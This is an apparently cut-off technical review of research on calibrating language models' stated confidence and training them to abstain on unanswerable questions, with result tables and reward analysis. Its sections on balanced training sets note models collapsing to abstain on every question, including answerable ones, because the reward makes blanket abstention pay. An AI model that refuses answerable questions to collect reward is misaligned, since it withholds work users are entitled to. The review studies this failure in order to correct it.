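Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems. A model that nearly always states 95% rarely states 30%, so it has little chance to learn that 30% would get a higher reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often.

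The proposed remedy, *CalibSFT*, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of the 50 answers that were right and that response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the answers were right, the target is 70% for a right response and 20% for a wrong one. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model sees low confidence as often as high. It learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

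Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on eight other datasets, mostly of factual questions and reading comprehension.

| Training | Math AUROC | Math ECE | New datasets AUROC | New datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR alone | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
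| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the new datasets, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on them while rising on math. The model's confidence was lower in general, but it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better in other subjects. RLCR alone reduced ECE less but improved AUROC. Using both gave the best results on every measure in the table, and CalibSFT also improved AUROC and ECE on the new datasets when combined with four other reinforcement learning methods.

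Training with CalibSFT before RLCR also made confidence more responsive to difficulty. Across the eight new datasets, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.73 with both and 0.51 with RLCR alone.

### Transfer between math and code

Ma and colleagues designed *DCPO*, one of those four methods, because they found that RLCR reduced accuracy. On the 2024 competition problems, RLCR solved 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary RLVR and 41.6% for DCPO. The derivation of RLCR shows only that the best possible model would lose no accuracy, and training may not find that model. In math tests by Wang and colleagues, however, RLCR was slightly more accurate than ordinary RLVR. DCPO rewards the answer only for being correct, and separately rewards the stated confidence for being close to a target. As in CalibSFT, the target combines whether that answer was correct with the share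 of sampled answers that were correct.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) compared these methods by training Qwen3-8B on either math or programming problems and testing each model on both. This measures transfer more cleanly than comparing scores on different datasets, because the test questions stay the same and only the training subject changes. Each cell below gives AUROC, then ECE.

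| Method | Code test, trained on code | Code test, trained on math | Math test, trained on math | Math test, trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 0.753 / 0.182 | 0.721 / 0.315 | 0.775 / 0.199 | 0.734 / 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.815 / 0.075 | 0.792 / 0.228 | 0.831 / 0.159 | 0.815 / 0.170 |
| DCPO | 0.776 / 0.153 | 0.746 / 0.330 | 0.848 / 0.217 | 0.755 / 0.205 |

In tests on code, training RLCR on math instead of code tripled its ECE but lowered its AUROC by only 0.023. The same change more than doubled DCPO's ECE, with a similarly small fall in AUROC. In tests on math, RLCR did almost as well after training on code as after training on math, but DCPO's ranking got clearly worse while its ECE hardly changed. Separating the two rewards, as DCPO does, therefore didn't improve transfer, and DCPO was also slightly worse than RLCR on the eight new datasets used by Wang and colleagues.

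A general reduction in confidence transfers very easily to new subjects, and it lowers ECE almost everywhere because untrained models are overconfident on most subjects. CalibSFT lowered ECE this way even as its confidence ranking got worse. But the right level of confidence for a new subject depends on how hard that subject is for the model, and this usually transferred poorly. RLCR, for example, was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. Compared with what training in the same subject achieves, ranking usually transferred better than level. A developer should test on at least one easy dataset, because blanket caution would make calibration worse there.

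Fan and colleagues also propose their own method, *CREDO*. It reads the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. Because this probability varies smoothly, training can adjust it directly rather than relying on the model to sample a better number. After training on code, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117 on math, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO.

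Fan and colleagues also applied part of this idea to the other methods without retraining. They replaced the confidence score the model wrote with the probability-weighted average of the scores it could have written. This raised AUROC for every method, both in and out of domain. For DCPO trained on code and tested on math, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.835, close to the 0.848 it reached after training on math, while ECE barely changed (0.205 and 0.203). The model's probabilities therefore still contained some of the ranking information that seemed to be lost in transfer.

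## Reinforcement learning on unanswerable questions

Calibration rewards need questions whose answers can be checked, but reinforcement learning can also reward a model for abstaining on questions that have no answer. Two studies of this training reached opposite results on transfer. In one, a model trained on altered math problems learned to abstain on nearly every unanswerable factual question in the test. In the other, a model trained on questions about dates almost stopped abstaining on other subjects.

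### Synthetic unanswerable math

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, first showed that ordinary RLVR on math makes models abstain less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable math word problems (UMWP) before training and on 8% afterward. To counter this, they built a dataset called SUM, for "synthetic unanswerable math", from about 40,000 competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini altered the problems in one of five ways:

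- deleting a necessary fact, such as the length of a race
- making a fact vague, so that "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20"
- adding an impossible condition, such as a machine that makes 30 cans every 0 minutes
- asking about something the problem doesn't mention, such as the marbles of a person who isn't in it
- deleting the question itself

The model could also leave a problem unchanged if it found no plausible edit. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, so roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" labels may be wrong.

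The reward is 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model estimates that a problem is unanswerable with probability *u*, and would be right with probability *p* if an answer exists. The expected reward is (1 − *u*)*p* for answering and *u* for abstaining, so abstaining is better when *u*/(1 − *u*) is above *p*. If the model is certain that an answer exists, *u* is zero and even a guess is at least as good as abstaining. The reward therefore trains models to recognize unanswerable questions, but not to say "I don't know" when an answer exists and they don't know it.

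The table shows how often four models abstained on unanswerable questions. Each cell gives the rate after ordinary RLVR, then the rate after the same training with 10% of the problems replaced by SUM problems.

| Model | UMWP (math) | SUM test (math) | SelfAware (factual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.99 |
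| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.35 |

The three larger models learned to abstain on math and also abstained far more on SelfAware, but their accuracy on GSM8K fell by two to five points. The 1.5B model learned almost nothing about abstaining on math, so its smaller gain on SelfAware is hard to explain as transfer.

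Song and colleagues also varied the share of SUM problems. At 1%, no model abstained much more than with none. At 10%, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 80% of unanswerable questions, averaged over the three tests, while the 1.5B model stayed at about 15%. At 30%, the 7B model reached about 95% and the 1.5B model about 90%, so the smaller model could learn to abstain but needed a larger share of SUM problems. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on answerable math. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy had fallen from 0.55 to 0.45, and Llama's from 0.36 to 0.25.

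### Why the SelfAware scores are weak evidence

Like R-Tuning's test, this one used only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions. All the answerable test questions were math, apart from some physics. Since every answerable problem in training was also math, a model could have learned to say "I don't know" to anything that doesn't look like a solvable math problem. It would then score close to 100% on SelfAware but also abstain on simple factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% could reflect either this behavior or excellent judgment.

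The low starting figures also exaggerate the gain, because they come from models that had already been through ordinary RLVR. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, using a prompt that allowed abstaining, and it abstained on 71% of the same SelfAware questions. The prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the rise from 9% to 99% probably reverses damage from the math training.

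Song and colleagues ended every question in their data with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box when unsure, and they counted only that boxed reply as an abstention. The instruction was therefore almost certainly present at test time. The results show that abstention transfers to a new subject, but not that it transfers to questions users ask without the instruction.

### Training on questions about time

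*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on TimeQA, which pairs long documents with questions about facts that change over time. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered Pierre Fabre, her husband from 1968 to 1974, but the correct response was "No Answer". About 12% of the training questions in the easier half of TimeQA are unanswerable.

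Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first imitated about 2,100 reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o1, and then went through reinforcement learning. On the easier questions, the trained model gave exactly the right response 43% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. This model and a 7B model were also trained with plain SFT, but reinforcement learning was not tried on the 7B model.

They then tested the models on 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable. The last column of the table gives *d′* ("d-prime"), calculated from the published counts. This signal-detection measure shows how well a model distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It equals the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, after converting both rates to positions on a normal curve. It is zero if the model abstains equally often on both, and it doesn't depend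 directly on how cautious the model is.

| Model and training | Correct abstentions (of 1,531) | False abstentions (of 1,469) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 1,266 | 1,047 | 0.4 |
| 1.5B, SFT | 1,052 | 665 | 0.6 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 7B, untrained | 193 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 7B, SFT | 1,062 | 330 | 1.3 |

The untrained model was already poor at choosing when to abstain. It abstained correctly 1,266 times, but it also abstained on 71% of the answerable questions. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of its abstentions, leaving only 11 correct ones, and *d′* stayed about the same, although a value based on 15 abstentions is very uncertain. On a set of MMLU questions, some with the correct option removed, the model's abstentions fell from 121 to nine, but eight of the nine were correct, compared with 18 of the 121. So the training mostly changed how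 readily the model abstained, and there is no clear sign that it got worse at choosing when to do so.

SFT also mainly changed the threshold for abstaining. It raised both correct and false abstentions in the 7B model and lowered both in the 1.5B model. The two models started with very different numbers of correct abstentions and ended with almost the same number. The small rises in *d′* may be real, but they are much less striking than the 7B model's increase from 193 to 1,062 correct abstentions.

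### Raising the share to 50%

Even on TimeQA, the reinforcement-trained model correctly abstained on only 123 of 322 unanswerable questions and wrongly abstained on 228 answerable ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a balanced training set, which kept all the unanswerable questions and an equal number of answerable ones. The new model abstained on every test question, including all 2,544 answerable ones, and scored 11% overall.

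The reward helps explain this. A correct abstention earns 1 point, while an answer to an answerable question earns up to 2, with one point for an exact match and up to one for sharing words with the reference answer. The next table compares two policies that require no judgment. The rewards for answering are estimated from the first trained model's test scores and exclude a bonus for correct formatting that either policy can earn.

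| Policy | Average reward, 12.4% unanswerable | Average reward, 50% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Always answer | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

With the original data, answering every question earns about eight times as much reward as always abstaining. With balanced data the two earn nearly the same, and always abstaining may well have earned more early in training, when the model's answers were worse. Always abstaining is also much easier to learn. The balanced set was only about a quarter the size of the original, which may have made the collapse more likely.

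### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree less when models of the same size are compared. Each trained a 1.5B model with about a tenth of the questions unanswerable, and neither model learned to abstain reliably, even on the kind of question it was trained on. SUM's strong results at that share come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues trained models of that size only with SFT. SUM's small model did learn to abstain once the share reached 30%, so the share needed seems to depend on model size. But that model was specialized for math, so size may not be the only reason it needed more unanswerable questions.

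The rewards also differ. A right answer on TimeQA earns twice as much as a correct abstention, so abstaining is better only when *u*/(1 − *u*) is above 2*p*, rather than above *p* as on SUM. If *p* is 0.5, a model should abstain on SUM when *u* is above one-third, but on TimeQA only when *u* is above one-half. Credit for partly matching answers raises the TimeQA threshold further.

The reward can't be the whole explanation, though. At a 50% share, SUM's reward favors blanket abstention even more strongly than TimeQA's, because an answer earns at most 1. Yet SUM's 1.5B model didn't collapse, and its accuracy on answerable math fell only from about 0.49 to 0.43. It could evidently tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. That may be easier with SUM, where a missing number can make a short problem visibly incomplete, than with TimeQA, where the model has to check dates across a long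 document. Flaws in the synthetic problems could also make them easier to recognize.

The choice of test may matter as much as the training. Like TimeQA questions, SQuAD questions come with a passage, and TimeQA training usually rewarded finding an answer in the text. One SQuAD question asks which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy. The passage says only that the symbol is often used in the Netherlands, but the trained model answered "Netherlands". SelfAware's questions, such as where all aliens are located, differ greatly from the math problems that SUM-trained models had learned to answer. Neither study tested its models on the other's data, which would help separate the effect of the test from that of the training.

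The abstention instruction doesn't explain the disagreement, because the TimeQA training prompt also included an instruction to print "No Answer" when a question had no correct answer.

### Abstain-R1

*Abstain-R1* is a 3B model trained in two stages. The first used 4,600 examples from many domains, mostly taken from AbstentionBench's datasets, with reasoning and responses written by DeepSeek-V3. The second was reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model received 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was wrong with the problem. On an answerable one, it received −1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Like SUM's original reward, this one encourages the model to guess whenever it predicts that an answer exists.

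The table compares the untrained model with the final one in eight domains. Both were prompted to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions.

| Domain | Correct abstention | False abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 6% → 69% | 5% → 0% | 47% → 71% |
| Biology | 20% → 82% | 34% → 25% | 55% → 67% |
| Social bias | 10% → 98% | 34% → 21% | 64% → 78% |
| Reading comprehension | 3% → 76% | 24% → 29% | 53% → 54% |
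| Medicine | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% | 39% → 43% |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% | 28% → 25% |
| World knowledge | 21% → 59% | 22% → 39% | 43% → 37% |
| Ethics | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% | 95% → 87% |

Correct abstention rose in every domain, usually by much more than false abstention. The trade-off was worst in world knowledge, where false abstention rose by 17.5 percentage points. But these results aren't evidence of transfer from math, because the first training stage included examples from all eight domains.

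Multiple-choice questions on subjects that neither stage covered are the better test of transfer, and selective abstention transferred to one of the three datasets. On PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure entities, correct abstention rose from 36% to 61%, while false abstention rose only from 9% to 12%. On MMLU, correct abstention didn't improve (15.0% before and 14.6% after). On the Carnatic music questions described earlier, correct abstention rose from 40% to 46%, but false abstention also rose, from 35% to 39%, so the model still had almost no ability to tell which questions to skip.

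Zhai and colleagues also tested the parts of the method on a combined test set covering the eight domains.

| Version | Correct abstention | False abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9% | 19% | 49% |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 59% | 23% | 50% |
| First stage only | 52% | 17% | 55% |
| Both stages, no unanswerable questions | 4% | 1% | 68% |
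| Both stages, no penalty for false abstention | 82% | 36% | 46% |
| Full method | 68% | 20% | 57% |

Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the gain in correct abstention without any training. Reinforcement learning raised correct abstention by 16 points over the first stage, but also raised false abstention by three points. The extra gain may have come mostly from math questions, which were the subject of the reinforcement learning and make up a large part of this test set. Removing the penalty for false abstention made the model much more cautious, which again shows how strongly the reward affects the threshold for abstaining.

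### Removing the instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models on a mixture that included TriviaQA and math problems, with a quarter of the math problems taken from SUM. Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions rose from 54% to 93%. They did not test on SelfAware's answerable questions, but they did test on SimpleQA, where every question has an answer. On SimpleQA, the model's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% of questions and its right answers from 2.7% to 0.7%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted therefore rose from about 4% to 12%, which is some evidence that it became more selective about which questions to answer, though it answered only about 6% of them after training.

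A separate experiment included an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts and in none of the test prompts. The trained model didn't abstain correctly on a single unanswerable question. This is more surprising than ConfQA's dependence on its instruction, because every ConfQA training prompt included one. One possible reason is that the model never said "I don't know" without the instruction during training, so that half of the training had no abstentions to reward. CalibSFT was designed to fix this problem. The experiment's brief write-up doesn't give the trained model's abstention rate with the instruction or the untrained model's rate without it.

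Explicitly inviting a model to abstain can also make it abstain on questions it can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that choose "Unknown" on true-or-false reasoning questions and then answer the same questions correctly once that option is removed. A model trained and tested with an abstention instruction may therefore partly be learning how strongly to react to the instruction. The effect of training doesn't have to depend on the instruction, since *AbstentionOPSD* made models abstain more often in tests without one.

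### Checks before and after training

Before training, a developer can calculate what a model would earn by always answering or by always abstaining, given the planned reward and share of unanswerable questions. If either strategy would earn close to what a model with good judgment would, the reward or the share needs to change. The developer should then try several shares on the model they plan to use, because a share that works for a 7B model may do nothing for a smaller one.

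Developers should track correct and false abstention separately during training, including on a subject outside the training data. Abstention can change quickly. SUM's instruction-tuned models often reached their final abstention level within 50 training steps, and Wang and colleagues' MiMo-7B stopped giving many of its wrong answers well before it began giving more right ones.

The final test of a model trained on SUM should add SelfAware's answerable questions as controls, and a set such as SQuAD 2.0, whose writers made the unanswerable questions look like the answerable ones. *TIAR* (2026) comes closer to this standard. Pan, Zhao and colleagues trained on 656 questions from CRAG, gave abstentions a larger learning signal when the model's other attempts at a question were mostly wrong, and tested on all of AbstentionBench. Their Llama 3.1 8B model had 99% precision and 64% recall on unanswerable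 math, but only 77% and 47% on questions with false premises. They compare it with other trained models but not the untrained one, so these figures don't show how much of the behavior came from training.

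## Training on a single unanswerable question

*AbstentionOPSD*, from November 2026, trains a model on one unanswerable question, with no label or reference answer, whereas training on SUM uses thousands of labeled problems. The larger models trained on the single question abstained much more often when information was missing, even in history and science, without being instructed to.

The method targets the failure that s1.1 showed on the ladder question, where a reasoning model detects that information is missing but answers anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, measured this gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the abstention rate of a 30B Qwen3 model from 21% to 64% on questions with missing information. But the trained model detected the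 problem in 78% of cases, so it still answered some questions it had recognized as incomplete.

### How the method works

1. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model and gives it a two-sentence instruction. It should answer if the given information is sufficient and abstain if it is not.
2. The model being trained sees no instruction, only a question about a payphone. After 16 minutes the price drops to $0.20 a minute, and the question asks what a 36-minute call costs. The price of the first 16 minutes is missing. The model writes 32 responses, including its reasoning.
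3. The frozen copy reads the same responses. At each *token* (a word or part of a word), it calculates the probability it would have given to every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to those of the prompted copy.

The model repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times, writing 320 responses in total. This is a form of *on-policy distillation*, in which one model learns to match another's token probabilities on text that the learner wrote. The comparison therefore includes the points where the model starts to invent a price.

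The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average over responses of

(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln [*p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*)]

where *T* is the number of tokens in the response. At position *t*, *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to token *v*, and *q*ₜ(*v*) is the prompted copy's probability for the same token. The inner sum is the *reverse KL divergence*. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Dividing by *T* prevents long responses from dominating the training.

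Suppose the model has just identified the price as missing. It gives 90% probability to a token that begins a guess and 10% to one that begins an abstention, while the prompted copy gives 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. Training reduces this divergence by moving probability from guessing to abstaining.

Freezing the copy probably makes the training more stable. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same loss to train a model on medical questions. Accuracy was 56.8% with a frozen copy and 50.0% with a copy that changed along with the model.

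### Results for three model sizes

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. Of these 744 questions, 320 are math problems similar to the training question. The other 424, which the researchers call out-of-domain, come from the parts of *AbstentionBench* based on MMLU math, MMLU history and GPQA. In the table, "prompt" means the untrained model with the abstention instruction. All the trained models ran without that instruction.

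| Model and method | All questions correct | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained | False abstention | Out-of-domain correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 67.7% | 84.7% | 53.5% | 0.3% | 62.0% |
| 1.7B, prompt | 75.5% | 82.6% | 69.6% | 0.6% | 71.9% |
| 1.7B, 1,120 questions | 75.4% | 85.3% | 67.1% | 0.3% | 71.2% |
| 1.7B, one question | 73.1% | 83.8% | 64.1% | 0.3% | 70.8% |
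| 4B, untrained | 66.9% | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| 4B, prompt | 81.9% | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 77.8% |
| 4B, 1,120 questions | 82.8% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% | 78.8% |
| 4B, 672 unanswerable questions | 86.0% | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 83.3% |
| 4B, one question | 86.6% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% | 83.3% |
| 8B, untrained | 68.0% | 92.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| 8B, prompt | 83.9% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 81.1% |
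| 8B, 1,120 questions | 84.7% | 91.5% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 81.1% |
| 8B, one question | 87.4% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 2.6% | 84.4% |

In the 4B and 8B models, training on one question beat both the prompt and training on 1,120 questions. About two-fifths of those 1,120 were answerable, and the model and its prompted copy already behaved almost alike on such questions, so the model could learn little from them. Without the answerable questions, the larger dataset did as well as the single question and caused fewer false abstentions, so the advantage of using one question is that it needs far less data.

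The gain over the prompt also depends on what share of users' questions are unanswerable. Compared with the prompted model, the 4B model trained on one question abstained on more of the unanswerable questions (by 11.3 percentage points) but got fewer of the answerable ones right (by 3.2 points). At those rates, it gives more correct responses overall only if more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable, and 54% of the test questions were.

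The 1.7B model did worse after training than with the prompt. Its overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates and then fell to 73.1%. The final figures don't fit the researchers' explanation that the model grew more cautious. False abstention was no higher than before training, and the model abstained on fewer unanswerable questions than with the prompt. Stopping after four updates would have helped, but a developer would need separate validation questions to know when to stop.

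The out-of-domain score covers a narrower range of questions than its name suggests, because 266 of the 424 are math. GPQA is a more demanding test of transfer. The 4B model's abstention rate on GPQA's unanswerable questions nearly tripled to 72.5%, though there were only 40 of them.

### Which training questions work

The researchers trained the 4B model on other single questions to find out what it had learned from the payphone problem. One was the same problem with the missing price restored. Others described situations without math, such as an unnamed option chosen under an unstated rule.

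| Training question | All questions correct | Unanswerable: abstained | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payphone, price missing | 86.6% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone, price restored | 66.1% | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Answerable arithmetic problem | 74.3% | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Answerable algebra problem | 69.1% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Five situations without math (average) | 80.7% | 76.7% | 5.4% |
| Situation without math, rule stated | 68.8% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
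| Request to answer "a general question" | 83.2% | 76.2% | 0.6% |

Restoring one sentence removed the whole gain, so the missing information matters much more than the subject or wording. But other factors can also have an effect, because training on the answerable arithmetic problem, about picking apples, raised abstention from 47.0% to 60.9%.

The situations without math show that the training question needn't resemble the test questions. However, false abstention was higher, and reasoning on unanswerable questions averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 2,117 after training on the payphone problem and 4,524 before any training. Some responses never finished. Training on the request to answer "a general question", with no question supplied, worked better. Abstention and false-abstention rates were within two points of the prompt's, and the model got slightly more answerable questions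 right than before training.

The researchers also propose a way to choose a training question without using labels. The untrained model answers each candidate question four times, and the loss measures how far its probabilities differ from the prompted copy's. They ranked 599 supposedly unanswerable questions from largest to smallest difference and trained on six of them. The table also includes the payphone problem.

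| Rank | What the question asks | Disagreement | All test questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many emails Jack received, after facts about Mary's cake | 0.341 | 83.9% |
| 2 | Vince's age, given only Liam's | 0.310 | 82.5% |
| 299 | The cost of potting soil, with no price | 0.091 | 82.1% |
| 300 | How many children live in a county, after facts about bananas | 0.091 | 81.7% |
| 541 | The cost of the payphone call | 0.043 | 86.6% |
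| 598 | The smallest number of coins that fits several conditions | 0.022 | 68.4% |
| 599 | The largest angle of a triangle | 0.018 | 66.7% |

Among the six selected questions, accuracy follows disagreement perfectly. But the payphone problem gave the best result despite ranking 541st, so the ranking is mainly useful for finding questions that teach the model nothing.

The two lowest-ranked questions also seem to be mislabeled as unanswerable. The last one describes a triangle whose larger angles are two and three times the smallest. The angles must be 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so the answer is 90. The coin problem still has a unique answer, 155, without the sentence its editors removed. The prompted copy had good reason not to abstain on either. Among the five questions that really lack information, the rank correlation between disagreement and accuracy is zero.

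A developer who chose the top-ranked question would have reached 83.9%, two points higher than with the prompt. This is a more realistic estimate of how well the method works than the payphone result.

Models can also learn a lot from a single question on tasks other than abstention. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a small model to match a stronger one on a single math problem. After 300 updates, it had made 87% of the gain from training on about 17,000 problems. Because the model writes new responses at every update, even one problem produces many different reasoning steps, and the stronger model provides a target at each token. Training on sixteen varied problems matched training on the full dataset. A few varied unanswerable questions might likewise be safer than one, but *AbstentionOPSD* doesn't test this.

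### What changes inside the model

The probes detected missing premises equally well before and after training, so training seems to change what the model does after detecting one. To check this, a separate language model read the 4B model's reasoning for all 404 unanswerable questions without seeing the final answers. It judged that the reasoning identified the problem in 316 cases before training and 356 after. The 4B model still gave an unsupported answer in 135 of the 316 cases (43%) before training, but in only 16 of the 356 (4.5%) after.

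Work by other groups supports the idea that noticing that a question is unanswerable and abstaining from it are partly separate. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found a direction in models' activations that separates answerable math and code questions from impossible ones, even though the models often answer the impossible ones. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of model components.

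The researchers also compared *gradients*, the directions in which training examples would push the model's weights. A cosine similarity of 1 means two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The payphone problem's gradient had a similarity of 0.81 with the average gradient for unanswerable questions outside the training data, compared with 0.52 for the version with the price restored. This helps explain why training on one question can substitute for training on many. But the unanswerable questions used in the comparison were also math problems, and across different training questions, gradient similarity was only weakly related to accuracy.

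The payphone gradient was almost unrelated to the gradients for solving math problems (0.05) and for refusing harmful requests (−0.03). After training, the model refused 63 of 64 harmful requests, up from 60, and still refused none of 64 harmless ones.

### Judgment or a permanent prompt?

The model is trained to reproduce its own behavior when given an instruction, so the simplest interpretation is that training makes the instruction permanent. The trained 4B model abstained more than its prompted copy but showed no sign of better judgment. Its *d′*, which measures how well a model separates unanswerable from answerable questions, was about 2.9, compared with 3.2 for the prompted copy. This difference is uncertain because the trained model made only 11 false abstentions and the prompted copy two. The extra abstentions seem to result from a higher threshold for answering.

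The loss compares the trained model with its prompted copy only on the payphone problem. Nothing in the training limits how far the change goes on other questions, so the trained model can exceed the prompted copy there. Ye and colleagues, who trained models to keep a prompt's effect without the prompt, also found that trained models did better than prompted ones. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% without the prompt, 66.4% with it and 76.3% after training. They trained it on many medical questions, however, so practice on the task could explain part of that gain.

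Training a model to abstain without an instruction is still useful. ConfQA's abstention mostly disappeared without its instruction, while *AbstentionOPSD* trained models to abstain without one. But developers may later add a similar instruction to a product's system prompt, which can hurt performance. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restored prompts or hints that models had been trained to do without. In eight of 14 setups, accuracy fell, and the models often got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the added text. An extra penalty for responding differently with and without the text reduced this harm in 12 of the 14. *AbstentionOPSD* tested its trained models only without the instruction, so a developer should test them with it too.

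Shorter reasoning may also lower accuracy on hard problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to match copies of themselves that were given the solutions to math problems. The trained models' reasoning contained fewer expressions of doubt, and one model lost about 40% of its accuracy on hard competition problems. The risk is probably smaller in *AbstentionOPSD*, where the prompted copy is not given solutions. But the test includes only ten answerable competition problems, too few to rule out a loss of accuracy.

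### Missing information is not missing knowledge

The subject and sometimes the answer format changed between training and testing, but the reason for abstaining was still missing information. The payphone problem refers to "that price" without giving one, and the unanswerable history and science questions lack context that *AbstentionBench* removed. One GPQA question, for example, consists only of "What is its oscillation frequency?" and four formulas to choose from. Some of the transfer may come from noticing words like "that" and "its" that refer to something never mentioned, which would not help with a question that reads naturally but omits a necessary number.

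The results therefore provide no evidence that the model would abstain when a question is complete but the model doesn't know the answer. In that case, the prompted copy may be just as confident in a wrong answer as the model being trained, which would leave no disagreement to learn from. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest using a stronger teacher model or checking facts by search.

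The instruction could also cause false abstention on factual questions. It tells the copy to abstain if the question is unanswerable "from the given information", but a trivia question normally supplies no information, so the model has to answer from memory. Testing on TriviaQA would show whether the trained model still answers questions when it knows the facts, and testing on SimpleQA would show whether it abstains when it doesn't. All three models are from the Qwen3 family, so the method also needs testing on other families. In the researchers' early trials, models with a different attention design were more sensitive to the size of each update.

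## Internal signals of uncertainty and what they predict

A model trained to abstain on trivia can abstain for the right reason on chemistry questions only if its activations differ between chemistry questions it can answer and those it can't. The difference also has to be roughly the same as on trivia, because training linked "I don't know" to the activation patterns present on trivia questions.

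Two measurements made before training predicted how well abstention would transfer: whether a wrong answer depends on what the model has stored about the subject, and how far a question lies from a probe's decision boundary. Other signals, such as the similarity between probes trained on different tasks, are only correlated with transfer.

### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, researchers run a model on many questions and record its activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the question or answer. Each question then has a list of several thousand numbers, *h*, and a label such as "right" or "wrong". The researchers fit a weight for each number, plus a constant *b*, so that

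P(right) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

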